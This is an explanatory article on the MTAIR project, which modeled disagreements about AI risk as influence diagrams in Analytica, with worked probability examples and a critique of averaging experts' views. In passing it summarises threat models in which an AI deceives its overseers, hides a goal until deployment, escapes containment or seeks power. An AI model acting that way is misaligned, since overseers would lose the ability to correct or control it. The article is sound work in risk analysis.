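# The MTAIR introduction post and its method of modeling AI risk disagreements in Analytica

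## What did the 2021 post propose, and why?

Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) is a research project that maps the disputed claims behind arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its members wanted to draw those claims as one connected diagram and later attach probabilities to them, so that readers could trace how a belief about computer hardware, for example, affects a belief about human extinction. David Manheim, who trained in public policy and decision theory, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) introduced the project on 16 August 2021. Their post appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work.

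The post is the first in a series of eight. David Manheim's sequence page, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), has an earlier date, 28 July, which is probably when he set the page up. The later posts cover analogies and general assumptions about intelligence, the routes by which advanced AI might arrive, how suddenly it might improve, the worry that a trained system will develop goals of its own, the effect of safety research, the ways things could go wrong, and finally how to gather experts' judgments. Different team members built different parts of the map and wrote up the parts they had built.

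Manheim and Englander led the project with Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and thirteen others worked on it at various times. APL paid for the first year but declined to pay for a second, and the Long-Term Future Fund then gave Manheim $80,000 to continue, according to the fund's *May 2021* grant report (2021).

### The trouble with the debate

People who fear an AI catastrophe often fear different things. Some picture a single powerful agent that pursues the wrong goal and hides this until nobody can stop it. Others picture a gradual process in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, small faults accumulate, and economic incentives to continue outweigh each warning. The two scenarios have similar outcomes but share few premises, so a critic who shows that AI will improve gradually seriously weakens the case for the first while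 barely affecting the case for the second.

Manheim and Englander complained that written debate hides this. They observed that exchanges about AI risk run long and fill up with sub-arguments, implicit assumptions and references to arguments made elsewhere. Many of the disputed points also depend on one another. Someone who changes their mind about whether advanced AI will behave like an agent should reconsider whether its failures will be visible in advance, and then which safety research is worth doing. In an essay or a comment thread, readers have to keep track of these dependencies themselves.

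The team wanted the map to show *cruxes* above all. A crux is a disputed claim that underlies a larger disagreement, so that changing one's mind about the claim would change one's conclusion. The team's later summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), defines cruxes simply as "crucial disagreements". Many disagreements are not cruxes. Two researchers can differ by a decade on when AI will match human scientists and still be equally worried, for the same reasons. The date is then not a crux between them, though it may well be one between either of them and someone else.

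Later work offers some evidence that taking arguments apart in this way is worth the effort. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the chains of premises behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI and classifies the points where they diverge. In the debate over existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up a larger share of these points than of the claims in the arguments overall. Forecasts can't be settled by looking them up, so if this finding is right, much of the disagreement is over questions to which informed people can reasonably assign different probabilities, which is the kind of disagreement MTAIR's designers had in mind.

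### What kind of AI the argument is about

The project's title refers to *transformative AI*, AI that has very large effects on society. This definition doesn't specify what the machine can do, which makes it awkward to model. The team therefore worked mostly with *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. Manheim and Englander treat HLMI as a precursor of transformative AI and a likely cause of it.

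The definition of HLMI is demanding. Managers, scientists and company founders all do information-processing work that requires understanding the physical and social world, so a machine that excelled at only a few technical tasks would not qualify. But machines may qualify "individually or collectively", so a large collection of specialised systems would count as HLMI if together they could perform the required range of tasks, even if no single system resembled a person.

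The team chose the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) over "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" because it thought many people associate those phrases with assumptions about what intelligence is or what form advanced AI will take. The choice is especially important in a map of disagreements, because a definition that required a single unified mind would exclude from the start the view that advanced AI will be a collection of services.

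### The map of 2019

MTAIR built directly on a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in August 2019 in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. The diagram showed the claims they considered both important and controversial in AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. They thought the field had plenty of arguments for AI risk but too little analysis of why a person might favour one over another.

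Most of the boxes in Cottier and Shah's diagram hold hypotheses, phrased as questions. "Agentive AGI?" is about whether the first artificial general intelligence will best be understood as a unitary agent pursuing goals without limit, and "Discontinuity to AGI?" is about whether capabilities will jump on the way there. Other boxes hold scenarios, problems and approaches to safety research. The arrows represent flows of evidence or "soft relations", and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to treat them as logical implications. Some arrows are labeled Yes, No or Defer, with a line of reasoning beside the label, and they told readers not to follow an arrow if they disagreed with its reasoning.

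For example, a reader who answers yes to the map's "Agentive AGI?" question has more reason to expect what the post calls inconspicuous failure, a catastrophe that is overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate, because a goal-directed system may have an incentive to deceive and will find a way round any particular safeguard. That expectation favours research aiming at something close to mathematical proof that a system is safe. A reader who answers no can more easily accept a looser approach, in which developers watch for problems and correct course as they go. The diagram lets two people who disagree about whether safety needs proofs see that they may really disagree about agency, a question several boxes earlier in the map.

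Cottier and Shah deliberately kept the scope narrow. They left out premises that safety researchers mostly accepted already, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and did not list every reason for or against each hypothesis. Looking back, they said they had included ideas closely tied to AI systems "optimizing adversarially against humans", provided someone had explained the idea well enough for the two of them to find it plausible.

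One commenter pointed out what that rule excluded. The map dealt with accidents, so it omitted deliberate misuse of AI and the ways AI could worsen other dangers, such as nuclear war. It also omitted non-technical factors that affect accidents, such as whether AI developers will be careful by default. Shah was on record as expecting developers to generally fix safety problems properly, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter's impression was that many at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism on the subject, expected superficial patches. How careful developers are affects how far anyone can rely on correcting course along the way, however good the technical tools are.

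Cottier agreed with most of this. He called the question about developers a real crux and said the map should be extended in that direction. He was more hesitant about misuse, because he suspected that too little had been written on catastrophic misuse to map, and that somebody would first have to lay out the best arguments. That is a fair practical reason for leaving misuse out, since a map of disagreements needs disagreements to draw on, but readers could wrongly assume that the map covers all the risks rather than only the well-discussed ones.

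The format also caused problems, because a flat diagram with fifty separate explanations soon becomes hard to read and even harder to maintain. Cottier and Shah made the diagram in Google Drawings and had no software that could embed their commentary, so they put it in a long list underneath. When another reader asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to humans being economically outcompeted, the reply was that some months had passed, nobody had written down the reason in detail, and the original thinking could only be guessed at. A different connection was left out because it was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget".

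### What MTAIR meant to add

Manheim and Englander presented their project as an extension of this map. Cottier joined the team and wrote or co-wrote three of the eight posts, and Shah gave feedback. They proposed to add more hypotheses and more recent research, and to replace the informal drawing with a model that could hold explicit probabilities, measures of uncertainty and data. The new model covered the timing of advanced AI at length, which a commenter had noted was missing from the 2019 diagram. It also included some of the politics, such as possible races between companies or governments to build HLMI, but largely left out misuse. It was meant to estimate the risk of two kinds of catastrophe, in which misaligned AI gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world or humanity gradually loses control.

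The work fell into two parts, and in August 2021 they stood at very different stages.

The team had already drawn a preliminary version of the qualitative map in Analytica, a modeling program, and was still extending it. The map shows how hypotheses relate to one another, which hypotheses proposed technical and governance work depends on or would affect, and what catastrophes might follow. The team based the map's structure on a literature review and its members' own understanding, with considerable feedback from outside researchers. Eth was still combining the separately built pieces when the series began.

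Manheim and Englander described the quantitative model as "still largely in the planning phase". They planned to ask experts for probabilities and for their views on how the model should be built, let users replace any of these with their own, and calculate the results. They wrote that a finished model could give a rough probability that transformative AI would arrive by a given date, that a given catastrophe would happen, or that a given approach would prevent one.

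Those numbers were meant to help people choose between safety strategies. Suppose a funder is weighing a theoretical research programme that needs twenty years against a cruder technique that could be ready in five. If hardware improves faster than expected, HLMI probably comes sooner, and the long programme is less likely to finish in time. The funder could change the hardware assumption in the model and see how much the case for each option changed. Hardware progress was one of Manheim and Englander's two examples, and the other was a shift of existential risk towards nearer-term failures. They also thought the exercise would be useful to people who rejected the model's outputs, because provisional values are enough to test how sensitive a decision is to its assumptions.

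By August 2021 the project was behind the timetable in its grant application, which the Long-Term Future Fund quoted in its report. For 2020–2021 the team had promised to write up its understanding of the main uncertainties in a series of posts, hold a series of expert consultations, and publish the results with an interactive probabilistic model. The write-up was now being published, but most of the consultations and most of the work on a functioning model were still to come.

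Oliver Habryka, who assessed the application for the fund, backed it with reservations. He found the project "quite high-level and vague" and was wary of unfocused proposals from such a large team. His best guess was that the funding would give several promising researchers more time to think about AI risk in a fairly unconstrained way. (Eth was a guest manager at the fund that round and took no part in the decision.) The criticism of vagueness applies more to the plan's second half, the numbers, than to the qualitative map, which would soon fill several long and very specific posts. The introduction argues for the numbers without naming a particular funder or laboratory that wanted them or a pending decision they would inform.

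### An invitation to disagree

Manheim and Englander titled one part of their post "The Model is (Already) Wrong". They expected readers to dispute both the contents of the map and its connections. They asked readers to say where the map failed to capture their views and to name any missing uncertainty that might be a crux. They also asked readers to point out supposed cruxes that weren't cruxes or that seemed obvious, since what is obvious to one reader may be contentious to another. They wanted readers to report confusion too, because an unclear explanation can be mistaken for a real disagreement.

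On the sequence page, Manheim calls feedback a "critical secondary goal" and describes it as a form of expert engagement and elicitation, meaning drawing out what knowledgeable people think. The forum posts were in effect an early, informal round of the consultations planned for later. They were an easy way to find boxes missing from the model, but the feedback came from people who read the Alignment Forum and had the patience for a long technical series. People who thought the whole framing was wrong were perhaps the least likely to respond.

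The number of comments varied between posts. The Alignment Forum lists none under the introduction, eleven under the post on analogies and intelligence, eight under the one on paths to HLMI, six under the one on safety research and one under the one on takeoff. These counts may leave out comments made only on LessWrong, where the introduction earned a respectable 92 points from readers' votes. The lack of comments on the introduction is not very surprising, since the authors had asked mainly for criticism of the detailed parts. The lack of comments on the elicitation post and the failure modes post, which covers the model's main outputs, is more awkward.

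The introduction did not reach everyone who could have used it. In October 2021, two months after it came out, a reader of Cottier and Shah's old diagram reported having started to rebuild the diagram in a belief-network program, to put in numbers and calculate what to believe. The reader thought some arrows were missing. For instance, the reader expected good AI tools to make it easier to correct course, but the diagram had no arrow from the first to the second. Before going further, the reader wanted to know whether anyone still used the diagram and whether a newer version existed.

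## How does an Analytica diagram represent an argument about AI risk?

Like the MTAIR team, the reader who had begun rebuilding the 2019 diagram wanted to draw the argument in a form that a computer could also calculate. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, have used such drawings, called influence diagrams, since the 1970s. Analytica is a program for making them.

### Influence diagrams

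*A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) defines an influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph with three types of node. Chance nodes stand for uncertain quantities, decision nodes for choices, and value nodes for how much the decision-maker likes each outcome. The graph is directed because one-way arrows connect the nodes, and acyclic because following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute first used such a diagram in 1973, to help the US Defense Intelligence Agency see whether political conflict in the Persian Gulf called for more intelligence resources. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of the method's founding paper, recommended the diagram as one that computers could process and people without technical training could read.

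In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter uses the example of someone choosing a holiday activity. The weather and the weather forecast are chance nodes, the activity is a decision node, and the holidaymaker's satisfaction is a value node. Arrows run to satisfaction from both the weather and the activity. An arrow from the forecast to the activity means that the holidaymaker will see the forecast before choosing. Once the diagram has numbers, a computer can find the best activity for each possible forecast. It can also work out what the forecast is worth by deleting that last arrow and checking how far expected satisfaction falls.

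Almost all the nodes in MTAIR's map are chance nodes, and most of them represent disputed claims. One node that is not a chance node is the green one called Investment, at the top of the overview. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study on the Analytica software company's website, describes it as the decision about which research to fund. The nodes at the other end of the map represent catastrophes, and the model is supposed to produce a probability for each. A funder could at best see how likely each catastrophe was under each funding choice, and would have to weigh the harm against the cost of the research separately.

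The team was not the first to apply the technique to this subject. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined influence diagrams with fault trees, which engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. Their accident was a takeover by an AI that had repeatedly improved itself, and it required six conditions:

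- such a superintelligence is possible;
- somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum added decision nodes for interventions such as review boards for risky research. They assigned no probabilities, because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Their model is easier to understand than MTAIR's, partly because it covers only one kind of catastrophe. A reader who expects humanity to lose control gradually, with no single AI taking over, would find little in it to agree or disagree with.

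### Reading the notation

An oval or rounded rectangle with an ordinary outline is a variable node, which represents a hypothesis, a crux or a quantity such as the growth rate of the world economy. A rounded rectangle with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show a smaller diagram. Modules allow the overview to fit on a single screen, with several layers of detail underneath.

Small squares marked AND, OR or NOT combine claims. For instance, an AND square makes the model treat HLMI as misaligned only if somebody builds HLMI, nobody managed to align it beforehand, and people cannot correct its faults as they go. With an OR, any one of the inputs would be enough. Analytica also allows many other ways of combining nodes, such as weighted averages and arbitrary formulas, but these are hard to draw. Two models could therefore look identical on screen but produce different results, so anyone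 checking the argument has to read the formulas inside the nodes as well as the diagram.

Some claims matter in several parts of the model. Whether small improvements in intelligence are easy to make is a question in the module on analogies, but it also affects how hard it would be to evolve an intelligent program. The team used alias nodes to show such claims in more than one place. The *Alias nodes* page of Analytica's manual describes these as copies that refer to the same underlying variable. Their names appear in italics. A small arrowhead at the edge of a node, pointing to nothing visible, means that the node is connected to something elsewhere in the model. Colours group similar nodes and have no formal meaning.

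The two-way arrows are the one confusing feature of the diagrams. The model is acyclic, yet some pairs of modules are joined by an arrow with a head at each end, as though each influenced the other. Suppose that variable A in Module 1 informs variable B in Module 2. If Module 1 also contains an alias of a node from Module 2, Analytica adds a second arrowhead to record the alias, even though the influence runs only one way. Manheim and Englander warned readers about this. Influence can also run both ways between modules without forming a loop. According to Analytica's *Draw arrows*, an arrow between modules reflects any influence between the variables inside them, so one variable in the first module may inform a variable in the second while an unrelated pair runs the other way.

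### What an arrow means

An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the probability of B. *Influence Diagrams*, an explanation by Analytica's maker, Lumina, adds that A need not cause B. Manheim and Englander likewise described their map as "not a causal model per se". Some of its arrows represent causes, but the team drew them because they help estimate a probability.

For example, a driver who sees a fuel gauge at "full" has good reason to believe that the tank is full, so a model of the driver's beliefs can have an arrow from the gauge to the tank, even though pushing the needle up would not add any fuel. Shachter compares this diagram with one in which the arrow runs from the tank to the gauge, and shows that the two are equivalent as descriptions of probability, so a reading supports the same conclusions in both. They differ when somebody intervenes, because only the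 second correctly implies that tampering with the gauge does not change the amount of fuel in the tank.

MTAIR's map contains arrows of the first kind, which run from evidence to a claim. For example, one runs from recent progress in machine learning to the claim that small improvements in intelligence are easy. The progress is evidence that such improvements were already easy, not the cause of their being easy, just as the needle on a fuel gauge is evidence of how full the tank is.

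The way Analytica calculates also favours this convention. Many programs for Bayesian networks, which are influence diagrams without the decision and value nodes, can calculate backwards along an arrow, from an observed effect to its probable cause. Manheim explained in a forum thread, *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?* (2021), that Analytica can't pass evidence along unless the modeler has drawn a dependence in that direction. The modeler therefore has to put evidence upstream of the claim it supports, even when the causal order is the reverse.

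The map's notation does not distinguish causal arrows from merely informative ones. This does no harm in forecasting, but it makes choosing between research programmes harder. A funder wants to know what would change if the research went ahead, so every arrow on the path from the research to the catastrophe has to be causal. Anyone using the map to pick an intervention would have to check each arrow on that path.

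### From the inputs to the two catastrophes

The overview starts on the left with five inputs. Four cover developments in the world: neuroscience, hardware, progress in AI and what it still requires, and a possible race to build HLMI. The fifth collects analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about how hard intelligence is to produce.

These feed the part of the model that estimates when HLMI will arrive and what form it will take. One of its methods follows seven routes separately:

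- evolutionary algorithms;
- deep learning of the current kind;
- hybrids of statistical and hand-designed methods;
- approaches based on cognitive science;
- emulation of a whole brain;
- machines that borrow the brain's low-level workings without copying a particular brain;
- a catch-all for everything else.

Each route succeeds when both its hardware and its software are ready, and the model's arrival date is when the first route succeeds. The team then combines this date with estimates from other methods, such as extrapolating the trend in automation, giving each method a weight.

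Taking the earliest date among the seven routes tends to make the model's date too early. If all seven routes would really succeed in the same year, and the estimates for them contained independent errors, the earliest estimate would usually be one that erred early. Within each route, the bias is toward dates that are too late, since HLMI has to wait for the later of two requirements, and the later estimate is more likely to be one that erred late. The team pointed out both biases but did not know which was larger, so it corrected for neither.

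The middle of the map concerns what happens around and after HLMI. One module covers takeoff, meaning how fast and how smoothly AI improves from that point. Another covers mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. A fast takeoff leaves people less time to notice and fix faults. A system with a hidden goal may behave well until its developers deploy it, which makes its faults harder to notice.

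Safety agendas, or programmes of safety research, enter from the top and can reduce risk in two ways. Some aim to align HLMI before it exists, by specifying the right objective (outer alignment) and making sure that the trained system adopts it (inner alignment), with more basic theoretical research if necessary. Others aim to make HLMI corrigible, so that it allows people to correct it or switch it off and developers can deal with problems as they arise. Earlier parts of the map also affect this section, because the arrival date of HLMI determines how long researchers have and the kind of HLMI affects which research they need. The team said it was still working out the way many of the agendas were supposed to help, so its nodes for their success were only approximate.

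The two main outputs are at the bottom right. The first, Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI, covers cases in which one system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and uses it disastrously. For one version of this, the team sketched a calculation of whether the leading project could outgrow the rest of the world economy before its rivals caught up. They assumed that a project producing more than half of the world's economic output would already have taken over. If a project started with 1% of world output and doubled every year while everyone else stood still, it would pass half during the seventh year, so a two-year lead would be far too short. The team treated half of world output as an upper limit on the advantage required, since Hitler and Napoleon gained control of countries without first owning most of their economies.

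The second output, Loss of Control, can happen without such a winner. Many AI systems might pursue poor substitutes for what people want until civilisation can't recover. They might instead come to seek power and take it together. In a third scenario, the systems do as their owners ask, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value. This scenario doesn't depend on a technical failure, so it bypasses the Misaligned HLMI node.

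The team thought this part of its model was too binary. It ignored the possibility that people would lose control for a while and then regain it, and it left out worlds in which some HLMI systems were aligned and others were not. The second omission seems serious given the team's own aims, because many hopes for a good outcome rely on trustworthy systems restraining the others.

### One module in detail

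The hardware module asks how much computation a project to build HLMI could afford in a given year. Its central formula is a division:

compute available = project budget ÷ cost per unit of compute

If the budget triples and the cost halves, the project can afford six times as much. Most of the module is about how the budget and the cost change from year to year.

On the cost side, the model starts from current prices and assumes they keep falling while engineers can fit more transistors onto flat silicon chips. How fast prices fall and when this period ends are both uncertain. After that a new rate applies, which might depend on three-dimensional chips, optical computing or some other technology. Forecasters disagree widely about this later period. Some expect improvement to continue as fast as before, while others expect a plateau, so the model includes a chance each year that improvement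 stops. It also caps improvement at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, although computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less.

The budget begins at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. It follows the recent steep growth in AI spending for an uncertain number of years, then grows with the world economy. If companies race to build HLMI, the budget rises further, to a share of world output similar to that of technology firms' research budgets. If a government starts a large project, the budget rises to about 1% of the richest country's output, roughly the scale of the Apollo and Manhattan programmes. For an economy of $25 trillion a year, that would be $250 billion.

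A person who thinks HLMI is far away because chips will stop improving can see where that belief fits in the diagram and how much a government project might offset the stalled progress. The resulting estimate of available compute then passes to the module on paths to HLMI, which compares it with several estimates of the compute required. The lowest biological estimates are based on what a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and the highest on all of animal evolution.

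Because the model is acyclic, the module leaves out feedback loops. AI that falls short of HLMI could speed up economic growth, and a larger economy would support larger AI budgets, which would buy more compute and produce better AI. The team avoided this loop by leaving out the step from AI to economic growth. If that step is real, the model's budgets are too small and, other things being equal, its dates for HLMI are too late. The team also named a missing loop between hardware spending and hardware prices. The direction of that error is less clear, because large orders can lower chip prices through economies of scale or raise them through shortages.

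Modelers usually handle such a loop by spreading it over time. Shachter, for example, replaces a loop between prices and quantities with a sequence in which this period's price affects the next period's quantity, and so on. Analytica allows a loop as long as one of its links has a time lag, according to its manual. The team could therefore have let AI in one year raise output in the next, but someone would have had to estimate how much a given advance in AI adds to growth, which is also disputed.

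### Why the team used Analytica

The 2021 introduction gives almost no reasons for choosing Analytica. Manheim gave some that December in the forum thread about structured forecasting. There were few good alternatives, Manheim already knew the program, and the company behind it was happy to support the project.

Manheim also explained why the team had not built a large Bayesian network. In the usual kind, each node has a limited number of levels, and experts must supply a probability for every level under every combination of the node's inputs. A node with three levels and four three-level inputs has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 probabilities. Experts need to supply only 162 of them, because each set of three must add up to one, but that is still a lot to ask about a single node. In Analytica, the modeler can write a formula instead. For example, the hardware module divides budget by cost in one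 line, whereas a table would have to split both into ranges.

Another participant in the thread objected that MTAIR, once it had conditional probabilities, would be a Bayesian network anyway. The objection has merit mathematically, since any acyclic model that assigns each node a probability given its inputs is a Bayesian network, whatever program runs it. The advantages Manheim cited are mainly practical, and later technology has weakened them somewhat. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to extract Bayesian networks from written arguments in minutes rather than weeks, though the results were imperfect.

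Englander and two co-authors gave a fuller case for Analytica in 2023, when they published a smaller model with numbers in it. They liked its nested diagrams, its built-in documentation and its handling of arrays, which let a single node hold a different value for every year or every expert. Analytica also has built-in probability distributions, so a user can replace a single figure for economic growth with a range, and the program carries the uncertainty through to every result that depends on it. Co-author Lonnie Chrisman is chief technology officer of Lumina, which makes Analytica, so the recommendation was not disinterested. But Analytica does have these features, and Chrisman was not listed as a member of the team that drew the original map.

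In a 2021 reply to a reader, Englander said users could already expand and collapse the full graph and hover over a node to see an explanation, although the team had not yet written all of the explanations. With this feature, readers did not need to go through a long list of explanations like the one in the 2019 map. The team had also built a dashboard where people could enter their own numbers and get updated calculations, but was saving it for the project's second phase.

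Analytica's drawbacks were mostly about access. The desktop program ran only on Windows. Englander called the web version "a bit clunky and buggy", and the team had not used it, though a better one was on the way. By 2023, readers could run the smaller model in a browser.

The MTAIR project invited disagreement, but Analytica's licensing limited how readers could change the model. According to Analytica, the free edition lets people open a model of any size, change its inputs and run it, but not create more than 100 variables or other objects. Editing the full MTAIR model required what Manheim and Englander called the "expensive licensed version", though they offered to help people who wanted to edit only a part. Readers could therefore change a number for free, but if they thought an arrow was missing or the whole takeoff module was based on a mistake, they would have to pay for the software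 or persuade the team to revise the model.

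## How were disagreements to be made explicit and turned into numbers?

Manheim and Englander's introduction uses a chain of claims to illustrate disputes over both arrows and numbers. Whether HLMI will be agentive affects how likely it is to try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. They put no numbers on the chain, but it is short enough to work through by hand.

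### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Call the claims A (HLMI is agentive), S (it modifies itself or designs a successor), F (takeoff is fast) and C (there is a catastrophe). A forecaster named Nora gives A a probability of 60%. She gives S 50% if A is true and 10% if not, F 40% if S is true and 5% if not, and C 30% if F is true and 5% if not. Her probability of catastrophe then takes three steps:

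- P(S) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34
- P(F) = 0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.169
- P(C) = 0.169 × 0.3 + 0.831 × 0.05 = 0.092

She gets about 9.2%. To find out which of her beliefs matter most to this result, she can change them one at a time.

| Change to Nora's numbers | P(S) | P(F) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 16.9% | 9.2% |
| A falls from 60% to 20% | 18% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| F, if S is true, rises from 40% to 90% | 34% | 33.9% | 13.5% |
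| C, if F is false, rises from 5% to 20% | 34% | 16.9% | 21.7% |

Agency isn't much of a crux for Nora. Even if she became certain about it, her probability of catastrophe would only be 10.6% if HLMI is agentive or 7.1% if it isn't. She should care much more about whether a slow takeoff would be safe, because she thinks a slow takeoff is far more likely than a fast one.

Another forecaster, Paul, gives A only 10% but thinks that self-modification would lead to a fast takeoff with 90% probability. He agrees with Nora about everything else, and he also gets 9.2%, because his two disagreements with her cancel out. If both learned that HLMI would be agentive, Nora would go up to 10.6% and Paul to 16.9%. Agency is therefore more of a crux for Paul, but you couldn't tell this from their final answers, which are the same.

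In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later turned this kind of comparison into a measure. Their "value of information" is how much the answer to a question would change a forecast, allowing for how likely each answer is. A simple version is the average size of the change. By that measure, learning whether A is true would move Nora's probability of catastrophe by 1.7 percentage points, and learning whether F is true would move it by 7.

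McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then rated. The most informative question in their main comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, would on average resolve only about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The sample was tiny and some of the forecasts were snap judgments, but the result suggests that a single crux is unlikely to settle the debate.

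A question can be informative without being a crux between two particular people, since they may already agree on the answer. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) combines the two requirements by prompting a language model for sub-questions on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, with priority to those where the disagreement would most shift the estimate.

### Disagreeing about an arrow

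Suppose a third forecaster, Priya, rejects the arrow from A to S. She thinks developers will use any sufficiently capable AI to design its successor, whether or not it is agentive, so she gives S 34% either way. She agrees with Nora on the overall probability of every claim in the chain, including the 9.2% for catastrophe. But evidence about agency would change Nora's estimate and not Priya's.

Denying an arrow is a special case of changing numbers, since it means making the probability of S the same whether A is true or false. A user could switch an arrow off without redrawing the diagram, provided the model offered both probabilities as inputs. Adding an arrow is harder. Suppose Nora comes to think that agentive HLMI is also more dangerous in a slow takeoff, because it can deceive people. The model now needs an arrow from A to C, and C needs four probabilities instead of two. If she keeps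 the probability of C at 30% for any fast takeoff, but sets it for a slow one at 10% with agentive HLMI and 2% without, her total becomes 10.5%. Lowering the probability of A to 20% now cuts the total to 6.4%, a drop about three times as large as it was without the new arrow.

In the eighth post of the series, on elicitation, the team made a similar distinction between fundamental and numerical differences. In their example of a fundamental difference, some people think AI will be aligned by default, while others think vanishingly few possible AIs are aligned. In their numerical example, one person is 50% confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and another is 90% confident that it won't arrive before 2050. The two kinds are often mixed in practice, since the date a person expects may depend on a theory of how intelligence improves.

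*Why They Disagree* used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that 40.1% of the root disagreements over existential risk (those that don't depend on another disagreement) were about causes and 25.7% were about forecasts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed on a forecast (whether capabilities would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up) and on a causal question (whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable). A causal disagreement may be only about how strong an effect is, not whether an arrow exists. Still, the figures suggest that a model which let people change only its forecasts would miss much of the argument.

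### The planned calculation

Once the model had its data and estimates, whether from experts or from the user, Analytica would calculate the results by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run of Nora's model would first set HLMI as agentive with 60% probability, then use that result to draw the next one, and so on down the chain. About 920 of every 10,000 runs would end in catastrophe. A model with only four claims doesn't need simulation, but the same method can handle a large model in which many inputs are ranges of prices, dates or growth rates. More runs reduce the random error in the result but don't correct bad estimates.

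Users could base the calculation on a subset of experts, on a weighted average of their opinions, or on specific claims about the model's structure. For example, someone could run it using only the experts who expect a slow takeoff and compare the result with the result from the other experts.

Errors in different inputs tend to be correlated. An expert who overestimates how easy intelligence is to improve will probably set both P(S) and P(F) too high, so drawing the two separately would understate the chance that both are wrong in the same direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent. Modeling the relationships between inputs takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have forty-five.

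### What does an average of experts mean?

Chrisman (2012) explains in *Combination of Assessed Distributions* how Analytica can average experts' estimates. In the example, two experts estimate the future population of an imaginary city, one with a narrow range and the other with a wide one. For each Monte Carlo sample, the program picks one expert at random and uses that expert's distribution. It would pick a more heavily weighted expert more often.

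Chrisman points out a paradox in averaging. An expert is well calibrated if, say, the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The average of two well-calibrated experts' estimates is generally not well calibrated, and in this example it is also less informative than the narrower of the two. Chrisman answers that real experts are never perfectly calibrated, and that averaging helps cancel their errors, including overconfidence. Studies have found that combined estimates are usually more accurate than even the best single expert's. That is a good reason to average estimates of a city's population, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to check anyone's calibration against.

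Averaging can also produce a result that no expert believes when the inputs are part of a larger argument. Nora and Paul both put the risk of catastrophe at 9.2%. If the model averages their answers node by node, the probability of A is 35%, the probability of F if S is true is 65%, and the risk of catastrophe comes out at almost 9.9%. The average combines some of Nora's confidence in agency with some of Paul's confidence that self-modification leads to a fast takeoff. The modeler can avoid this by taking all the inputs for a given run from the same expert.

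That remedy doesn't fully work when experts disagree about structure. Suppose two experts agree that whether HLMI is agentive is unrelated to whether governments race to build it. One gives each claim a 90% probability and the other gives each 10%. Averaging their views gives a 50% probability for each claim and 41% for both being true, but two unrelated claims at 50% would both be true only 25% of the time. The average therefore implies a connection that both experts deny. This connection makes some sense for someone unsure which expert to trust, because learning that one claim is true is evidence for the expert who expected both. But both experts would say it is wrong as a description of how AI development works.

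Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, studied combining causal judgments by combining probabilities. They reached a "broadly negative" result and turned to methods that combine the causal judgments separately. According to *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pooled forecasts are useful for things like elections, which people have plenty of experience with, but experts on emerging technologies disagree about the basic mechanisms as well as the probabilities.

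Averaging forecasts is even more misleading when experts define HLMI differently. If one expert expects HLMI in 2036, meaning a collection of specialised services, and another expects it in 2060, meaning a single system that can do everything, the average of 2048 does not estimate when either will arrive.

The best argument for averaging experts' views is that people have to make decisions before the experts agree. The team argued that unresolved debates are themselves a form of uncertainty, so a decision-maker should arguably draw on several viewpoints. The average then represents the belief of someone who trusts each expert to a certain degree, not a consensus. Someone still has to choose how much weight each expert gets. Weather forecasters can weight competing models by their past accuracy, but Jackson and colleagues note that AI risk models have no comparable record of outcomes.

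They suggest running several models and comparing the results. Differences in the results show which structural assumptions matter most. Models with very different estimates of harm may still produce the same ranking of interventions. Comparing models seems closer to MTAIR's original purpose than taking a single average. When Englander and two co-authors put numbers into a smaller model in 2023, they had to decide how to handle the spread between experts.

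### Understanding the debate first

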